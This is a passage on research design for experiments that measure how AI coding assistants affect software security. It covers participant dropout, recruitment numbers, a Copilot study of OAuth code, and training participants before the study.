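Researchers should count everyone who was assigned a task, including those who give up. In the pilot for *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, one participant cancelled after learning that they would have to work without AI. The researchers then stopped telling participants that the study involved AI or different groups. It would also help to reveal the assignment only when a developer opens the task, because anyone who quits after that has started the task and counts as not finishing. Hickey and colleagues advise recruiting extra participants to allow for people who leave for unrelated reasons. If a study needs 820 participants and 15% might leave, it should recruit 820 / 0.85, or about 965.

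*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) used some of these methods. The researchers varied the order of two Java tasks and which one participants did with Copilot, and gave everyone a short tutorial on the tool. On the task that used OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts, more people produced working code with Copilot than without it, and the difference remained significant after adjustment for participants' backgrounds. The researchers couldn't guarantee that people in the control condition avoided AI, though screen recordings could have helped them check.

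A short tutorial may not be enough for agents. The AKE engineers still delegated trivial edits after eight weeks in which they were free to practise, and Fares and Herbold call for studies that follow people for longer. Participants should therefore have training and regular experience with the tool before the study starts, and the tool should be one developers currently use. Newer models will probably be available by the time a study this large is published. If the researchers keep the tasks and tests private, so that these don't end up in training data, they can repeat the experiment with newer tools.
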